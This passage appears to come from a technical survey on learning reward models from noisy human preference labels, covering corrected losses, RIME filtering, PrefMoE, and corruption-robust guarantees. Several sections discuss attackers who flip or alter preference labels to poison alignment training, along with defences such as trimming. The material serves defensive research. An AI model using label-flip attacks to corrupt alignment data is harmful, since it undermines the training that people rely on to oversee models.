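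| Predicted difference in return | Usual loss | Loss with e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Suppose the reward model correctly scores one trajectory 4 points above another. Under the usual Bradley-Terry loss, a wrong label for that pair produces a gradient 55 times as large as a correct label would. If the loss assumes that each label has a probability e = 0.1 of being flipped, the wrong label's gradient is only 8 times as large.

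Christiano and colleagues used this correction in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this corresponds to e = 0.05.

The correction also restores the relative sizes of reward differences. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and then flip 10% of their answers. With unlimited labels, the usual loss estimates true reward differences of 1 and 5 as 0.78 and 2.14, while the corrected loss recovers 1 and 5.

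These benefits depend on setting e correctly. The loss corrects only part of the distortion if e is too low, and exaggerates differences if e is too high. With e = 0.2 and no actual flips, it fits a true difference of 1 as 2.04, and the fitted value for any true difference above 1.39 grows without limit. A high e also makes the model's early mistakes harder to fix, because correct labels lose weight when they contradict a confident prediction. It is therefore safer to set e slightly too low than slightly too high.

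Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study a different correction. It suits people who deliberately randomise their answers for privacy, so that the flip rate is known exactly. Their loss replaces each label z, which is 0 or 1, with

(z − e) / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. If the true label is 1, the average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, so the errors from flipped labels cancel over many labels. But at a predicted difference of 4, a wrong label produces a gradient of size 1.11, which is larger than under the usual loss. The correction therefore suits large sets of labels better than a short ranking.

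### Filtering out implausible labels

A neural network usually learns patterns that many labels share before it memorises exceptions. *RIME* uses this to find wrong labels while a policy learns by trial and error. It computes −ln q for each label, which is large when the reward model finds the answer implausible, and compares the result with two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the label counts as trustworthy and stays in training.
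- Between the thresholds, the label drops out of that update.
- Above the upper threshold of 6.9, which means that q is below 0.001, the method reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.

RIME calculates the lower threshold from the labels it already treats as correct. If their largest loss is ρ, the model gives each of them a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A wrong label on a similar pair would then have a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss would be at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. For ρ = 0.2, this is 1.7. RIME adds a margin for uncertainty, which starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. With ρ = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter at first drops labels with a probability below 4%, and later those below 11%.

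*RIME* compares this filter with other protections when 30% of labels are flipped. All of these methods build on PEBBLE, which has no such protection. The table gives average returns for the walker and quadruped and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
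| Absolute-error loss | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Dropping the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing trains towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. It barely reduces the influence of a wrong label, which still has a weight of 0.93 at a difference of 4, and this probably explains why it hardly helped. The absolute-error loss gives much less weight to labels that contradict a confident model. The method that drops the highest losses discarded up to 30% of the labels. That limit matches the true flip rate, which someone using human labels wouldn't know.

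RIME worked better with both of its thresholds than with either one alone. On the button-pressing task, the success rate was 51.4% when the method only dropped labels, 35.1% when it only reversed them, and 80.0% when it did both. All three versions pretrained the reward model, before any labels arrived, to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Without this pretraining, the version that did both reached 64.7%.

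In one test, five students who knew nothing about robotics compared clips of the hopper robot to teach it backflips. Their answers contradicted an expert's hand-written reward nearly 40% of the time, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels.

RIME still performs better with more labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, its walker return was 493 with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000. Its success rate on button pressing was 38.8% with 10,000 labels and 80.0% with 20,000. Its thresholds also need tuning, which is harder without a simulator.

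### When filtering removes correct labels

The value of a filter depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose it removes 80% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it removes 240 wrong labels and 35 correct ones. If 20 are wrong, it removes 16 wrong labels and 49 correct ones.

The correct labels that a filter removes may also be the most useful. If every fast run in the rankings so far has ended in a fall, the reward model may have learned to penalize speed. A label that favors a fast run without a fall would correct this, but the filter may discard it because it is implausible under the model. The filter also keeps systematic errors that the reward model has already learned. For example, once the model has learned to reward upright posture, wrong labels that follow the posture rule are plausible under the model and stay in.

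Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME's filter to fixed logs. Their version uses three reward models to judge each label, and a reversed label stays reversed for only one pass through the data. On the medium-expert logs, where labels were cleaner, the filtered version scored about the same as a plain per-step model on halfcheetah and walker2d, and 10 points higher on hopper. These scores don't support their conclusion that the filter hurt performance on most of these logs because it discarded informative labels on close pairs.

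The filter raised the average score by 3.5 points on the three medium-expert logs and by 9.7 on the three medium-replay logs, which are noisier. On the five Meta-World tasks, it lowered success by about 2.5 points on three and raised it by 3 to 4 points on the other two. The loss of informative labels could plausibly explain the drops, but the drops are too small to confirm this.

T-REX's snippets also make filtering harder, because even a correct ranking mislabels many snippet pairs. An implausible snippet label therefore doesn't mean that the person made a mistake. Averaging the loss over many snippet pairs from the same two trajectories would give a fairer test of their ranking. If one trajectory appears in most of the implausible pairs, it is probably in the wrong place in the ranking, and the person can recheck it.

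### Several reward models for people with different criteria

Neither voting nor filtering is designed for people who want different things. When Yuan and colleagues tested rater variety by drawing the same number of labels from a larger pool of crowdworkers, RIME-offline, the plain per-step model and PrefMMT all scored lower.

PrefMoE, their alternative, changes the part of PrefMMT that combines the sequences of states and actions into rewards. It trains four versions of this part, called *experts*, along with a *router* that looks at the whole snippet and gives each expert a weight. The reward at step t is

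r̂ₜ = Σₖ gₖ r̂ₜ,ₖ,

where r̂ₜ,ₖ is expert k's reward and the weights gₖ add up to 1. If two experts give a step rewards of 2 and −1 and the router weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the step's reward is 1.1. On hopper's medium-replay log, one expert appeared to specialise in stability and another in forward progress.

Training includes a penalty that keeps each expert's average weight close to a quarter, because the preference loss alone does not make the router use all four experts. Without the penalty, the router came to rely on a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

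With labels from 100 crowdworkers, the average score on the six D4RL robot logs was 77.4 with one expert (the same as PrefMMT), about 81.6 with two, and 84.3 with four. With ten crowdworkers, the advantage of using more experts was negligible.

The extra experts didn't help on every task. PrefMoE scored 74.7% on opening a door, compared with 80.8% for PrefMMT, and the two were almost equal on closing a window. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the ten people who labelled these tasks judged by much the same standard, such as whether the gripper made contact with the door. They write that PrefMMT also won narrowly on the medium ant maze, but their table shows PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

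PrefMoE still produces one reward and one policy, which leaves open whose standard the policy should follow. If two groups want different behaviour, fitting a reward model to each group's labels would keep their standards separate. That requires enough labels from each group, and 2,000 labels from 100 people are only 20 per person.

### Guarantees when some of the data is arbitrary

Mathematical guarantees can cover errors that are neither random nor independent. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker sees all the labelled pairs and changes a share ε of them in any way, including by altering the trajectories. Its guarantee therefore also covers honest mistakes that affect no more than that share of the pairs.

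Their method fits the reward to the labels that are easiest to reconcile. It looks for the reward weights θ and the set S of pairs that maximise

Σ ln P_θ(label i), summed over the pairs i in S,

where S contains a share 1 − ε of all pairs. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the computer fits the weights, sets aside the ten least plausible labels, and fits again, choosing a new set of ten each time until the fit stops improving. An offline algorithm that tolerates corrupted data then trains the policy.

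The proof assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, that both the rewards and the environment's transitions are linear in d known features, and that the log contains enough data of the right kind. The table shows how the guaranteed limit on the policy's loss of return grows with ε, and how small ε must be for its largest term in ε to fall to 0.1, ignoring all other factors.

| What the log covers | Growth with ε | Share for a term of 0.1 |
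|---|---|---|
| Differences in every direction of the features | Almost ε | About 10% |
| The differences that matter for a good policy | √ε and ε^(1/4) | 0.01% |
| The same, with a further condition on the good policy's average features | √ε | 1% |

Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate on whatever the fewest pairs cover. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs show how bad a fall is, an attacker can reverse all 50 by changing 5% of the labels. If 400 pairs show it, the same attack leaves 350 correct.

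These results describe how the loss grows but don't predict how a real robot will perform. For a task with 1,000 steps, ten features and 1% corruption, the √ε bound is about 3 million if its unknown constants are set to 1. Under the same assumptions, no return can exceed about 3,200, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible outcome.

Zhou and colleagues study an easier problem, in which only the labels can be wrong and each choice involves a single step. They prove a bound that grows with √ε instead of ε^(1/4), or in proportion to ε with full coverage. They also found that a proof by Mandal and colleagues had left out a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This factor arises because nearly all choices go the same way when the differences in return are large, so the choices reveal little about the exact sizes of those differences. The July 2026 version of Mandal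 and colleagues' theorem includes an exponential factor.

Later work extends the guarantees to other settings. *SquareχPO* (2025) drops the linearity assumption for methods that learn a policy directly from labels, but allows only the labels to be wrong. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers several controllers, each with its own preferences. Its bounds grow with ε at nearly the same rate as those for one controller, but its algorithms take an impractical amount of computation unless one accepts a weaker kind of equilibrium.

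Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the K pairs whose features differ most, regardless of their labels, because flipping those labels would change training most. In their tests on comparisons of text responses, an attacker flipped 30% of the labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, trimming reduced the divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack instead steered training towards a chosen policy, trimming improved on a matched method without it by only 9%. The method's guarantee fails if K is smaller than the number of flips, and a larger K discards more clean data.

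This defence works better against sabotage than against honest mistakes. In a ranking of robot runs, the pairs that differ most are often easy to rank, such as an immediate fall and a long, fast run. A careful person rarely gets those pairs wrong, and the reward model learns a great deal from them.

### Pessimism over plausible rewards

A ranking usually fits many reward functions, and a policy that does well under one may do badly under another. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best one, and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. They build on two studies of clean labels from 2023, by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues. The chosen policy maximises

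min over plausible r of [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) ],

where J_r is the expected return under reward r and π_ref is a reference policy, such as the one that produced the log. Subtracting the reference policy's return matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Run A can serve as the reference in the example with distances and falls, which compared runs A to D under three sets of weights. Run B beats A by 0.2, 9 and 1.1 under the three sets. Run D beats A by 0.8 under the first set but scores 8 and 1.2 lower than A under the other two. The pessimistic choice is B because it beats A under every set, although D might have been the best run.

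Wrong labels make this set of plausible rewards larger, because the tolerance for a worse fit includes a term proportional to ε that doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. The policy therefore stays more cautious and may miss real improvements. Pessimism still has an advantage over training a policy directly from labels. Zhou and colleagues show that their pessimistic method needs good data only about the policy it is meant to match, while their bound for direct preference optimisation needs good data about all policies under consideration.

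Computing the worst case over all plausible rewards is impractical for large neural networks. OPRIDE, from Yang and colleagues, uses a simpler safeguard, lowering the discount factor where its value networks' estimates differ most. If the estimated future value is 100, changing the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces its contribution from 99 to 90. This helps only where the estimates differ. If a systematic error leads all the networks to assign high value to upright posture, their estimates will be similar and the discount factor will stay the same.

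### Choosing a remedy

The work can proceed in this order:

1. *Measure the error.* Ask people to judge at least 50 pairs twice, and have others judge the same pairs.
2. *Find its kind.* Watch the disputed pairs and note whether they are close, whether the mistakes look careless, and whether different people favour different qualities. Repeated answers won't expose a rule that everyone follows, so also watch the runs with the highest predicted returns.
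3. *Choose the remedy* from the table.
4. *Test it.* Set some labels aside before any filtering, and compare policies trained with and without the remedy.

| Kind of error | What to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on close pairs | Allow ties or leave the pairs out | Less detail in the ranking |
| Occasional careless answers | More pairs, and a flip rate in the loss | More answers, and an estimate of e |
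| One trajectory far out of place | Ask about it again | A few comparisons |
| Many random flips in a large set | Filtering | Tuning, and some correct labels |
| Different criteria | Separate reward models, or PrefMoE | More labels, or a blended reward |
| A shared, misleading rule | Clearer instructions, and pairs in which the rule and the goal conflict | New judgements |
| Deliberate sabotage | Trimming | Clean data, and a limit on the corrupted share |

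The labels set aside in step 4 will also contain errors, but removing the implausible labels from the test would make the filter look better than it is.
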